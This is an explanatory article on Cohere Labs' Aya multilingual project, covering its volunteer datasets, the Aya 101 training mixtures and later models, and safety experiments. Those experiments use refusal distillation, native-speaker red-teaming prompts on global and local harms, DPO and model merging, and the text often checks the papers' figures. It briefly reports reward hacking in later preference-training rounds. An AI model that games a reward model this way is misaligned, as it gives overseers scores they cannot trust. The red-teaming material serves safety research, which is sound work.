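# Aya: Cohere Labs' open-science project on multilingual models and safety

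## How Aya began: volunteers, data and the first model, 2022 to February 2024

Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, runs Aya to build open datasets and language models for languages that AI models work poorly in. The project began in January 2023 with thousands of volunteers around the world, who wrote and corrected training examples in their own languages. Its first model, Aya 101, came out in February 2024, and its latest model family, Tiny Aya, came out in February 2026. The name means "fern" in Twi, a language of Ghana, where the plant stands for endurance and resourcefulness.

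Cohere sells language models to businesses. Its research lab opened in 2022 as a nonprofit arm called Cohere For AI, a name it kept until 2025. Sara Hooker, who led the lab in those years, is a computer scientist who grew up in Africa and had earlier set up Google's research lab in Ghana. She wanted to open machine-learning research to people outside the few labs and countries that dominate it, and the lab ran an online community that independent researchers could join. Aya grew out of that community. *The Aya Movement at a glance*, a later Cohere For AI booklet, describes the project as "a protest against how research is done" as much as a technical contribution. On the day the model was released, Hooker said in Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* that the biggest goal was for the networks of collaborators to start their own projects.

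Ahmet Üstün was first author of the model paper, and Shivalika Singh of the data paper. Marzieh Fadaee and Julia Kreutzer co-wrote both papers with Hooker. Beyza Ermis worked on the public release before joining the core team for later models. The division between staff and volunteers was loose. Singh signed the data paper as a community member, and Irem Ergun, who co-wrote it, was also a community member before Cohere employed her.

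They chose to work on instruction tuning. After pretraining, its first round of training, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests by training it further on pairs of requests and good answers. Almost all such pairs were in English. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues noted in *Aya Model* (2024) that 73% of popular instruction datasets were mainly English, although the world has more than 7,000 languages. Most of the others are lower-resourced, meaning they have little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak them. Hausa has about 70 million speakers but, by a count in the lab's booklet, 1.5 research papers per million speakers, compared with 179 per million for German.

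### Recruiting and organising the volunteers

The lab divided the world into Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America and found six volunteers from those regions to serve as regional leads. The leads picked Language Ambassadors, native speakers who spread word of the project, ran joint writing sessions and looked for problems in the data. Over the life of the project, 84 people held that role, though some languages never had an ambassador. Most coordination took place on Discord, a chat service, with weekly calls to train newcomers. University departments, student developer clubs and a Rotaract club in Sri Lanka helped with events and publicity.

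Volunteers worked on the Aya Annotation Platform, a website the team built for them. Singh, Vargus and colleagues explained in *Aya Dataset* (2024) that small design choices affected who could take part. At first, the site accepted only Discord accounts, which few people use in some countries. After the team added Google accounts, users from several new countries signed up. The site also worked on phones, and 46% of users accessed it that way.

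Contributors could write a new request and answer, correct an existing pair, or rate someone else's correction. The team loaded about a million machine-translated pairs from 19 public datasets so that people had something to correct from the start. Other speakers corrected new pairs, and different speakers rated those corrections. Contributors didn't need to know anything about AI, and their submissions sometimes reflected this inexperience. One volunteer submitted 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic that used a passage of text as the request and its continuation as the answer, with no instruction.

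At first the leaderboard rewarded volume, with two points for a new pair and up to three for a correction. Halfway through, the team introduced a score that took account of quality:

Aya Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of corrections a volunteer made, and Q is the average mark, from 1 to 5, that other speakers gave them. C is the number of new pairs the volunteer wrote, and T₊/T is the share of favourable reviews those pairs received. A mark of 3 meant no noticeable difference, so any number of corrections averaging 3 added nothing to the score. Someone with 100 corrections at an average mark of 4.2, and 50 new pairs with 80% approval, would score 120 + 40 = 160. After the change, people contributed more and wrote longer answers. The guidelines had asked for length, and reviewers tended to prefer longer pairs, though the correlation was only 0.27.

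### Who took part, and for what reward

Published figures for the project's size do not all count the same thing. Singh and colleagues report 2,997 people in 119 countries, based on the number of accounts on the platform and the countries where the account holders lived. Üstün and colleagues also report 2,997 people, but in 110 countries, and neither paper explains the difference. The lab's publicity refers to "over 3,000 independent researchers", which looks like the same number rounded up, since the booklet elsewhere gives 2,997 platform users.

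None of these figures is a count of the people who wrote the data. The finished dataset has an average of 24.75 annotators for each of its 65 languages, or about 1,600 in all. Anyone who wrote in two languages counts twice in that total, so at most slightly more than half of those who signed up have work in the dataset. The term "independent researchers" overstates the involvement of the volunteers, who were active on five days on average.

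Contributions were very uneven across languages, with 58.8% in Asian languages and 27.4% in African ones. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, had the most pairs in the final dataset, 14,597, and Kurdish the fewest, 79. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the data, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did. The Zulu and Sindhi data therefore reflect one speaker's dialect, interests and mistakes, and there can have been little peer review to catch those mistakes. English had the most writers, 130, but it was a second language for 95 of them. The 35 keen volunteers who started on Burmese withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar, and conflict also forced the Armenian ambassador to drop out.

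Volunteers were unpaid but received credit for their work. They earned certificates and Aya clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions, and the lab printed the names of the most active volunteers. Several ambassadors became authors of the data paper. Some gifts never arrived because carriers would not ship to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars.

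By contrast, the professional annotators who checked 1,200 translated test prompts for the project earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour. One can object that a company that sells language models obtained some 200,000 examples from unpaid people, many of them in poorer countries, and then let any other company use them commercially. Singh and colleagues complain that the field undervalues people who make data, but they offer recognition as the remedy, and they describe volunteers who cared about community, identity and social justice. Some examples support that description. The Malagasy ambassador planned to use the data for speech apps that would help people who cannot read, and Telugu speakers added as many poems in the traditional Sathakam form as they could find, because chatbots had almost no information about it. The open licence makes the data as available to them as to Cohere. Still,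 this account of why people joined comes from the organisers, and the volunteers' good motives do not settle whether the company should have paid them.

### Three releases of data

The **Aya Dataset** contains 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, all written or corrected by volunteers. They wrote 138,844 from scratch. The other 65,270 are corrections, two thirds of them to other volunteers' new pairs. A language needed at least 50 contributions to be included. Reviewers approved about 81% of the volunteers' original pairs, compared with about 50% of pairs from xP3, the leading multilingual instruction dataset of the time. The reviewers were Aya volunteers themselves, which may have biased them in favor of Aya's pairs.

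The **Aya Collection** is far larger, with 513 million pairs in 114 languages, but hardly any of it is new writing. Part of it comes from 44 existing datasets, which were turned into requests and answers using templates, sentences with gaps that fluent speakers wrote. For example, a template can turn a file of news articles and headlines into requests to write a headline. The rest comes from 19 English datasets that the team translated with NLLB, an open machine-translation model that covers 200 languages and dialects. The volunteers' 204,000 pairs equal about 0.04% of the collection.

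For testing, the team made the **Aya Evaluation Suite**. It has 250 volunteer-written prompts in each of seven languages, and 200 English prompts that the translation model NLLB translated into 101 languages. Professionals then corrected the translations in six of those languages. In a question about which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary", NLLB had translated the options into Spanish as the words for "discouraged" and "tired". The editors changed 41% of the prompts in Arabic and 86.5% in Russian, which gives some idea of the quality of the translations. They fixed errors and also removed translationese, the unnatural wording that machine translation leaves in text. NLLB also translated much of Aya 101's training data, and nobody checked those translations line by line.

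### From mT5 to Aya 101

Aya 101 started from mT5, which Google had pretrained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text in 101 languages. BigScience, an open research workshop that began in 2021, had already assembled xP3, a set of 81 million templated examples in 46 languages, and trained mT5 on it to make an instruction-following model called mT0. Niklas Muennighoff, the first author of that work, later co-wrote both Aya papers. The Aya team wanted to double the number of languages. They also wanted users to be able to write requests in those languages, since the instructions in xP3 were in English.

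Üstün and colleagues chose mT5 for the number of languages it covered, although by 2023 it was several years old and weaker than newer models. A model adapts poorly to a language that was missing from its pretraining data. The Llama models were stronger but centred on English, BLOOM had been trained on fewer languages, and umT5, a successor to mT5, did no better in early trials. The team used the largest mT5, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but suspected that even this was too small for 101 languages. In their tests, accuracy on new tasks rose from 45.9% with a 1.2-billion-parameter version to 73.9% with the largest.

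Wolof-speaking volunteers in Senegal had contributed enough for their language to enter the Aya Dataset, but the team had to leave it out of the training because mT5 had not been pretrained on Wolof. Hooker called the model "an important bandaid" in Axios, and said one remaining problem was that models failed to learn languages missing from their pretraining.

The training data came to 203 million examples, of which the budget allowed the model to see only 25 million. The team therefore had to decide how much of the budget each source should get, and tried three weightings:

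| Source | Examples available | Human-heavy | Template-heavy | Translation-heavy (final model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 199,500 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Aya Collection, templates | 18.9 million | 4% | 10% | 1.5% |
| xP3x | 168 million | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Other openly licensed datasets | 1.65 million | 6% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Aya Collection, translations | 7.5 million | 30% | 20% | 47.5% |
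| Translated answers from Command | 6.8 million | 15% | 10% | 22.5% |

xP3x is an enlarged xP3 that covers all 101 languages. At least two reviewers read every template in it, and they threw out half of the English ones and more than a third of the rest, mostly for tiny answers, near-duplicates or bad grammar. Command is Cohere's commercial model. The team took 61,872 prompts from conversations that people had shared with ChatGPT, discarded ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI's terms forbid training on them, had Command answer instead, and translated the results into 93 languages. Cohere's terms contain a similar ban, which the company waived for the project.

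### What the volunteers' data was worth

The human-heavy weighting drew a quarter of the 25 million training examples, or 6.25 million, from only 199,500 pairs, so the model saw each pair about 31 times. Üstün and colleagues write that this weighting commonly had the lowest average scores of the three. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model memorises repeated examples instead of learning general patterns. Their published scores only partly support this. The baseline in the table is mT0x, a version of mT0 that the team trained on unpruned xP3x to have a comparison model covering the same 101 languages.

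| Test | mT0x | Human-heavy | Template-heavy | Translation-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Translation into English (spBLEU) | 20.2 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| Translation from English (spBLEU) | 14.5 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Summarising (RougeLsum) | 21.4 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Question answering (F1) | 76.1 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

The human-heavy model ties with the final model on the first row and comes second of the three on all the others. The template-heavy mixture repeated the same pairs about 25 times and still did best on three rows, so overfitting does not explain much either. The three mixtures differ mainly in how they divide the remainder between templates and translations, so comparing them shows little about human writing itself.

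A test of open-ended answers decided the matter. GPT-4, judging in five languages, preferred the translation-heavy model to the template-heavy one by 47% to 31%, so the final model took 70% of its training from translated text. Üstün and colleagues don't report this comparison for the human-heavy model, though open-ended answers are where one would most expect the volunteers' writing to help. The final model still trained on each volunteer's pair about 12 times, and the Aya Dataset made up a tenth of the training with a thousandth of the examples.

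Better evidence comes from an experiment that added the sources one after another. Accuracy on unseen tasks rose mostly when the team pruned xP3x and added the new templates, and translation improved mostly with the translated data. Open-ended answers, again judged by a model, improved at every step, including the last, when the team added the volunteers' pairs. That is a good result for such a small source, because the mixture already contained everything else. The volunteers' pairs were probably good but too few, as a year's work by a large community had supplied less than 1% of one training run.

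### How good the model was

Aya 101 scored 13.1% higher than mT0x, in relative terms, on tasks where a model chooses among given answers, and 11.7% higher on tasks where it generates text. Professional annotators in seven languages also compared the two models' answers. Aya 101's win rate, the share of prompts on which they preferred its answer, was 75% according to the paper's introduction and 77% according to its results section.

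These margins are partly due to mT0x being a weak baseline. More than half of the data in xP3x comes from a handful of datasets, and mT0x did much worse than the original mT0, which scored 72.9% on the unseen tasks. Aya 101 scored only one percentage point higher than mT0, though it covered more than twice as many languages. Aya 101 also gave better open-ended answers than mT0, but the standard was low, since mT0's answers averaged 49 characters and Aya's averaged 310. On a multilingual version of MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing gets 25%, Aya 101 averaged 37.3% and mT0x 30.8%.

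Human evaluators judged the model in seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish), all of which the team classified as higher-resourced, although lower-resourced languages were the project's main concern. GPT-4 judged responses in ten languages, of which only Telugu is lower-resourced. For most of the model's 51 lower-resourced languages, the evidence comes from the translation test, where the model's scores for that group were 47% higher than mT0x's. This is a large improvement, but translating sentences is a narrower skill than answering people's questions.

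The annotators who preferred Aya's answers also complained that the model repeated itself, went off topic, got facts wrong and made grammatical mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian. Üstün and colleagues suspected that errors in the translated training data were the main cause. They could not say how much translationese harmed the model compared with how much the extra languages helped it, and described their experiments on this as early guidance. The paper also covers Aya Safe, a variant with safety training.

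The team released the model and all three sets of data under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. The choice of licence had shaped the training data from the start. The team tried to use only sources whose licences allowed commercial use, and academic datasets with short answers are overrepresented among those. Later Aya models came with more restrictive terms.

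## Making Aya safer in many languages: the experiments of 2024

Aya Safe, the variant of Aya 101 with safety training, addressed a known weakness of multilingual models. If their safety training is only in English, they often comply with harmful requests in other languages. Üstün and colleagues wanted Aya to refuse such requests in every language it covered, although hardly any safety data existed outside English.

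### Teaching Aya 101 to refuse

The team first tried a safety preamble, an instruction placed before each request. It told the model to check whether the request was harmful and, if so, to explain that it does not engage in such requests. With a machine-translated preamble, an early version of Aya refused 88% of harmful requests on average, and at least 72% in every language tested. But preambles can make models refuse harmless requests, and in early trials this one also raised the probability of toxic text about racial and gender groups by about 19%. Its list of forbidden qualities had steered the model towards violence and crime.

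Safety context distillation, which earlier researchers had used only in single-language settings, keeps the refusals and drops the preamble:

1. The team collected 1,360 harmful requests per language from two public test sets, AdvBench and XSafety, and machine-translated them into the languages those sets lacked.
2. A teacher model, the early version of Aya, answered each request with the translated preamble in front of it, and so usually refused.
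3. The team discarded about 3% of the answers as too short, too long or too repetitive. They paired the rest with the original requests, without the preamble.
4. They added these pairs to Aya's ordinary training data with a weight of 3%, and trained Aya Safe on the result.

The teacher had probably learned to refuse from Cohere's Command model, which had generated some of its training data. The teacher's refusals often described it as a model trained by Cohere.

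Human judges then read answers to 120 new requests in each of English, Arabic and Hindi. They counted an answer as harmful if it stayed on topic and gave usable help. Aya gave harmful answers to 89–90% of the requests and Aya Safe to 4–11%, with Hindi the worst. In GPT-4's ratings of 11 languages, the average share of harmful answers fell from 82% for Aya to 5% for Aya Safe. Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, the two languages with the least data, needed the most safety training. At a weight of 0.5%, Aya Safe still gave harmful answers to 26% of requests in Zulu and 31% in Scottish Gaelic, compared with 3% and 10% at the full weight.

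The paper's introduction gives the reduction as "78–89%", which does not fit these results. The reduction was 78 to 86 percentage points, or about 88% to 96% in relative terms. The 78 therefore appears to be in percentage points, but 89 is not the upper end of either range. Most readers would take the quoted range as a relative reduction and so underestimate the improvement.

GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on an average of 93% of ratings, but the published scores imply that people marked five of Aya Safe's 120 English answers as harmful and that GPT-4 caught only one of them.

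Safety training lowered scores on the general benchmarks by between 0.2 and 3.2 points. On open-ended questions, people preferred Aya's answers 36% of the time and Aya Safe's 28%, with the rest tied. Annotators found the refusals apologetic and repetitive. Aya Safe was also 2 to 5 points worse than Aya at recognising toxic comments, which is a safety task.

People who download the model probably don't get this protection. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101* lists five sources of training data for the public weights, and the refusals are not among them. The card never mentions Aya Safe, but it also doesn't specify which version the lab released.

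That untreated model, which had received no safety training in any language, was no less safe in Arabic or Hindi than in English. Earlier findings about other models seem to contradict this, but those models had received safety training, mostly in English. GPT-4 rated Aya's answers harmful least often in Zulu (65%) and Scottish Gaelic (71%). Üstün and colleagues attribute these lower rates to Aya's weaker skills in those languages, since a model that writes Zulu poorly also gives poor instructions in it.

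### Toxicity and gender bias

A model can refuse dangerous requests and still produce insults that nobody asked for. To test for this, the team gave the models the first halves of harmless sentences in 14 languages and had them write 25 continuations of each. Google's Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the continuations for toxicity. Aya and Aya Safe both had an average 8% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation, lower than the comparison model, mT0x. Training on refusals therefore made little difference to this kind of toxicity.

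All the models had their worst toxicity scores in German and Portuguese, but the scoring tool, Perspective, may be the cause. Üstün and colleagues cite earlier research in which Perspective rated German content as significantly more toxic than English or Italian content. In a separate test with sentence openings about gender, race and religion, Aya was less toxic than mT0x in six languages but more toxic in English, particularly about Asian people, white men and Indian men.

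To test for gender bias, the team had the models translate English sentences about people's jobs into eight languages that mark gender. If a sentence mentions a nurse and "his shift", for example, a correct Spanish translation uses the masculine word for nurse. Aya Safe got the gender right 52.5% of the time, Aya 51.8% and mT0x 49.5%. The gap in scores between male and female cases was 24.1 points for mT0x and 17.0 for Aya Safe. However, Aya relied more on stereotypes than mT0x. It was 22.3 points more accurate when the person's gender fitted the stereotype of the job, compared with 19.4 points for mT0x.

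### Fine-tuning or retrieval

The month after Aya 101 came out, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, compared two ways of reducing toxicity in nine languages. Six were higher-resourced European languages, and the others were Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The study used mGPT, another multilingual model. Both methods change the model's score for each possible next word:

adjusted score = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

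Here z is the model's score for the word, z⁺ is the word's score from a non-toxic source, and z⁻ is its score from a toxic one. The constant α, set to 2, controls the strength of the correction. A word that is common in toxic text and rare in other text becomes less likely. In DExperts, the two sources are language models fine-tuned on toxic and non-toxic comments. In Goodtriever, they are stores of such comments, which the system searches for similar passages as it writes. A language can be added to Goodtriever by adding text to the stores, without changing any model's weights.

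With original comments in the six European languages, Goodtriever cut worst-case toxicity (the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts) by 38%, and DExperts cut it by 28%. With comments translated from English, the reductions were 44% and 32%. This is surprising, because translation made toxic sentences score as milder in almost every language. Pozzobon and colleagues think the most likely reason is that much of Perspective's training data was translated from English. If so, the advantage of translated data comes from how Perspective scores text, and people reading the output might not notice it. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues had already found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that human raters often disagreed with high automatic toxicity scores after strong detoxification.

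Goodtriever's lead over DExperts also depended on the data. With the same sentences translated into every language, DExperts cut toxicity in Arabic, Hindi and Korean by only 12%, compared with 31% for Goodtriever. With different sentences in each language, DExperts cut toxicity by 43% in those three languages and matched Goodtriever, at 38%, in the higher-resourced ones. Fine-tuned models can apply what they learn in one language to another, so they benefit from seeing different sentences in each.

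### Global and local harm

Aya Safe was trained on requests written in English and then translated. Üstün and colleagues admitted that it therefore captured only an "Anglo-centric view of harmfulness". In June 2024, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues tried to correct this in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* by starting from harms that speakers of each language had described.

Paid native speakers wrote red-teaming prompts, which are requests that test whether a model will produce harmful output. The resulting Aya Red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts in Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. They cover nine kinds of harm, including hate speech, self-harm and violence. The writers also labelled each prompt as a global harm, which people almost everywhere would recognise, or a local one, which people need knowledge of a culture or its history to recognise.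 For example, to see the harm in a Filipino prompt about why the Badjao should not be educated, a reader needs to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the prompts are local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

The boundary is unclear. The instructions for writers included a warning that many earlier submissions had got this label wrong. The paper's example of a local harm includes a request about seppuku, a Japanese form of ritual suicide, but readers can see the danger in it without knowing Japanese history.

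### Training on preferences

The prompts were too few to train on, and preference training requires pairs of answers, one better than the other. The team therefore generated most of the data. They took 100 prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Command R+, a newer Cohere model, write variations. Command R+ and a model from the later Aya 23 family each answered the variations, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This process produced 5,457 safety examples.

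For general skills, the researchers translated 10,000 English prompts and their preferred answers, had Command R+ write another answer in each language, and again used GPT-4 to choose the better one. GPT-4 chose Command R+'s answer over the translation 74% of the time in French and 80% in Spanish, but only 43% in Hindi. When it chose Command R+'s answer, the training pushed the model away from the unnatural phrasing common in translations.

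They trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in six of the languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino, which it did not support. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers came first, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses the rejected answers. DPO adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

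- x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
- β, here 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.
- σ squeezes the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, and −log turns that number into a penalty.

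At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

The team compared training data made up of 0%, 15% and 100% safety examples. The 15% mixture was meant to resemble the training of a commercial model. *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, a follow-up by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (October 2024), reports the scores for all three. Harm is the relative change in harmful answers, and both measures compare the trained model with the original Aya 23 model.

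| Safety data | Harm, fine-tuning only | Win rate, fine-tuning only | Harm, with DPO | Win rate, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −41.4% | 70.0% | −39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% | −56.6% | 67.4% | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| 100% | −64.4% | 64.8% | −68.2% | 75.0% |

In the headline result, the 15% mixture with DPO cut harmful output by 54.7% and had a win rate of 71%. However, training with no safety examples also cut harm by 39.2%. The starting model had no safety training, and the general examples may have passed on some of Command R+'s safer behavior. DPO improved the quality of answers more than their safety, since fine-tuning alone reduced harm slightly more at 15%. With DPO, training only on safety data gave the best scores on both measures, although the team had expected it to damage general ability. But the general test used only 200 translated prompts, and translation ability fell below the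 starting model's.

### Results by language and type of harm

For the headline figure, the team translated the English prompts into the other five languages so that all languages were tested on the same prompts. On the prompts written by native speakers, harm fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, short of the reduction of at least 37% across languages claimed in the introduction. Local harm in French rose. Aakanksha and colleagues had no explanation and called for more research.

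They also trained models on only one type of harm. These are the reductions with DPO and the 15% mixture:

| Harms in the training data | Fall in local harm | Fall in global harm |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Local only | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| Both | 59.7% | 64.3% |

Training on local examples alone worked best even against global harm. If this holds up, developers should collect culturally specific examples even when they care mainly about universal dangers. But adding global examples to local ones oddly removed the whole benefit, and the scores have no error ranges. With fine-tuning alone, the advantage on global harm was much smaller, at 69.5% compared with 64.8%. The unclear distinction between "local" and "global" labels may also help explain the result, because a model that trains on "local" prompts about suicide also learns about a global harm.

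### GPT-4 as the judge

All these figures depend on GPT-4's judgement of what is harmful. To check that judgement, the team paid native speakers to rate a sample of answers in the six languages.

| Judge | Harmful before training | Harmful after training with DPO | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.8% | 14.4% | 53% |
| People | 56.7% | 30.5% | 46% |

Aakanksha and colleagues call the agreement between people and GPT-4 high, but on the original model's answers it was 66.8%, and two judges who called answers harmful at these rates would agree about 47% of the time by chance. Human and GPT-4 ratings both show that training reduced harm considerably, but the headline reduction of 54.7% is probably several points too high, and a little under half is a safer estimate. The amount of harm that remains is a bigger problem. People found about twice as much as GPT-4 did, and after training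 they still rated nearly a third of the answers harmful.

GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers in the training data. The models may have learned to give answers that GPT-4 in particular rates as safe, which would inflate the scores it gave them. Aakanksha and colleagues suspect GPT-4 is also less reliable at judging local harms, where cultural knowledge matters most.

### Merging models instead of mixing data

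The October follow-up examined whether developers could avoid searching for the right mixture of safety and general data by training one model on each and merging them, which means combining their weights into a single model. According to *MergeMix* (2026), a later paper on merging, averaging models that share a starting point often gives better results than the best of them, and the merged model costs no more to run than any one of them.

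Aakanksha and colleagues merged a model trained only on general data with one trained only on safety data, using four methods:

- **Linear merging** takes a weighted average of each parameter. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, equal weights give 0.4.
- **SLERP** moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line, which better preserves their geometry.
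- **TIES** ignores small changes from training. Where the models changed a parameter in opposite directions, it settles on one direction and averages only the changes that agree.
- **DARE-TIES** randomly drops some of the changes before applying TIES.

They compared the merged models with a single model that had trained on the 15% mixture. With DPO, the results were:

| Model | Change in harmful answers | Win rate |
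|---|---|---|
| 15% safety mixture | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| Linear | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | −65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | −55.9% | 78.5% |

No single model achieved both of the gains reported in the abstract, which were up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety. TIES merging raised safety by 10.4 points but lowered general performance by 7.4. Linear merging without DPO produced the 8% gain, but the resulting model was less safe than the model trained on the data mixture. SLERP gave the best balance, with gains of 3.1 points in safety and 7.0 in general performance.

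The 15% mixture is also easy to beat. The safety-only model, one of the two merged models, had already beaten it on both measures, with 68.2% less harm and a 75.0% win rate. Compared with that model, SLERP gained 3 points in general performance and lost about 10 in safety. GPT-4 was again the judge, and SLERP's 3-point safety gain over the mixture is smaller than the 7-point gap between GPT-4 and people in the Prism check. *Merge to Mix* (2025) gives merging some support, reporting that merged models sometimes outperformed models trained on the combined data.

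Merging can also combine models trained in different languages. The team trained six models, each in one language with 15% safety data, and merged them with TIES. The merged model was up to 6.6 points better in safety and 3.8 in general performance than a single model trained on all six languages. In principle, a team could train a model for its own language and merge it into a shared one. But merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better than merging all six, by about 2 points in safety and 6 in general performance. In *DivMerge*, Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty with merging tasks, which interfere with one another more as their number grows.

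## Later models and the lab behind them, May 2024 to December 2026

In May 2024 the lab released Aya 23, a successor to Aya 101 that works in 23 languages instead of 101 and comes in versions with 8 billion and 35 billion parameters. In *Aya 23*, Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024) describe it as an experiment in depth rather than breadth. They attribute part of Aya 101's weakness to the "curse of multilinguality". Languages compete for a model's fixed capacity, so adding more of them eventually makes the model worse at each one.

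The choice of 23 languages was also practical. The team wanted to replace the ageing mT5 with Cohere's own Command models, which were pretrained on those languages. Adding languages after pretraining is hard, so Aya used the same list.

### What Aya 23 gained and who lost coverage

The new models did better on almost every test:

| Test | Aya 101 (13B) | Aya 23 8B | Aya 23 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
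| MMLU exam, 14 languages (%) | 41.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 |
| School mathematics, 7 languages (%) | 8.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| Translation into English (spBLEU) | 35.9 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Summarising (RougeL) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 30.9 |
| Harmful answers, 6 languages (%) | 84.0 | 51.9 | 26.2 |

Paid annotators in five languages preferred the 8B Aya 23 model's answers to Aya 101's by 50.8% to 35.6%, with the rest tied. When GPT-4 judged answers in ten languages, the 8B model's win rate was 82.4%. The annotators saw unfinished versions of Aya 23, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

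Neither model had any safety training aimed at harmful requests. They probably learned to refuse from the 1.63 million training answers that Cohere's Command R+ had written. The 8B model's rate of harmful answers fell by 38%. Aryabumi and colleagues write that the rate fell by at least half on average, which is true only of the 35B model.

These gains don't measure how much the curse had weakened Aya 101, because Aya 23 also had a newer and stronger base model. The team credits both changes but did not separate their effects. Later research suggests that the curse may be weaker than developers assumed in 2024. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures* (2025) reports no significant curse as the number of training languages grew, at least in models of the size it tested. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) covers 13 languages and attributes many reported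 losses to poor data, which developers can correct.

About half the world's population speaks at least one of the 23 languages. Thirteen of them are European, Hindi is the only one from South Asia, and none comes from sub-Saharan Africa. The new model dropped Bengali, Telugu, Burmese, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. It also dropped Malagasy, the language with the most pairs in the volunteers' dataset. Only 55,000 of the volunteers' 204,000 pairs were in languages it covers. Aryabumi and colleagues acknowledged that the list underrepresents Asia and Africa and promised to return to those languages.

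### The methods behind Aya Expanse

Aya Expanse followed in late 2024 in two sizes, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. It covered the same 23 languages, but the lab trained the models differently after pretraining.

The first new method was multilingual arbitrage, in which several "teacher" models answer each prompt. A reward model, trained to score answers, rates them, and only the best answer goes into the student model's training data. Developers often use a single stronger teacher instead, but no teacher is best in every language, and the student picks up its teacher's weaknesses.

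*Multilingual Arbitration* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 10,000 prompts in each of seven languages. The nine teachers included general multilingual models, models for groups of related languages, and single-language models for Chinese and Turkish. The student was Aya 23 8B. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a student with randomly chosen teachers by 56% to 26%. Against students with a single teacher, its average lead was 19.5 points. To save compute, another version uses a small model to predict from the prompt alone which teacher will do best, and only that teacher answers. This version beat random choice by 46% to 33%.

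Odumakinde and colleagues say the largest improvements were in low-resource languages, but they tested only languages among the 23 that Aya 23 covers. Cohere also owns the reward model, so other researchers can't repeat the work exactly.

A related method, active inheritance, selects training answers for one measurable trait instead of overall quality. Shimabucoro and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM See, LLM Do* that student models were surprisingly sensitive to the traits of their teacher models, even when the prompts looked neutral. By choosing training answers with more varied vocabulary or less toxicity, they could make the student's vocabulary more varied or its answers less toxic.

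Preference training came next. Almost all existing preference data was in English, and improving a model in some languages often makes it worse in others. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the lab had earlier made its own multilingual pairs. A strong model wrote the preferred answer directly in the target language, and the rejected answer was translated from a weaker model's English. For Expanse, the team began DPO with the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from arbitrage. It then ran three more rounds on fresh answers from the model itself, which the reward model ranked. Further rounds added little and sometimes led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher with the reward model without giving better answers.

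The team also merged models throughout the process. It trained separate models for different language families and then averaged their weights. Every language group included English, French and Spanish to keep the models compatible. A plain weighted average was more consistent than SLERP or TIES, although SLERP had given the best balance in the lab's earlier safety experiments. Merging helped the 32B model up to three times as much as the 8B model.

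Dang and colleagues tracked the 8B model's win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B after each step:

| Stage | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B, for comparison | 39.1% |
| Expanse after arbitrage | 48.2% |
| After merging | 53.3% |
| After preference training | 60.4% |

The total gain is 21.3 points, although the report gives it as 20.3. Expanse started from a newer Command model than Aya 23 did, so arbitrage may account for only part of the first 9.1 points.

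### How good Expanse was

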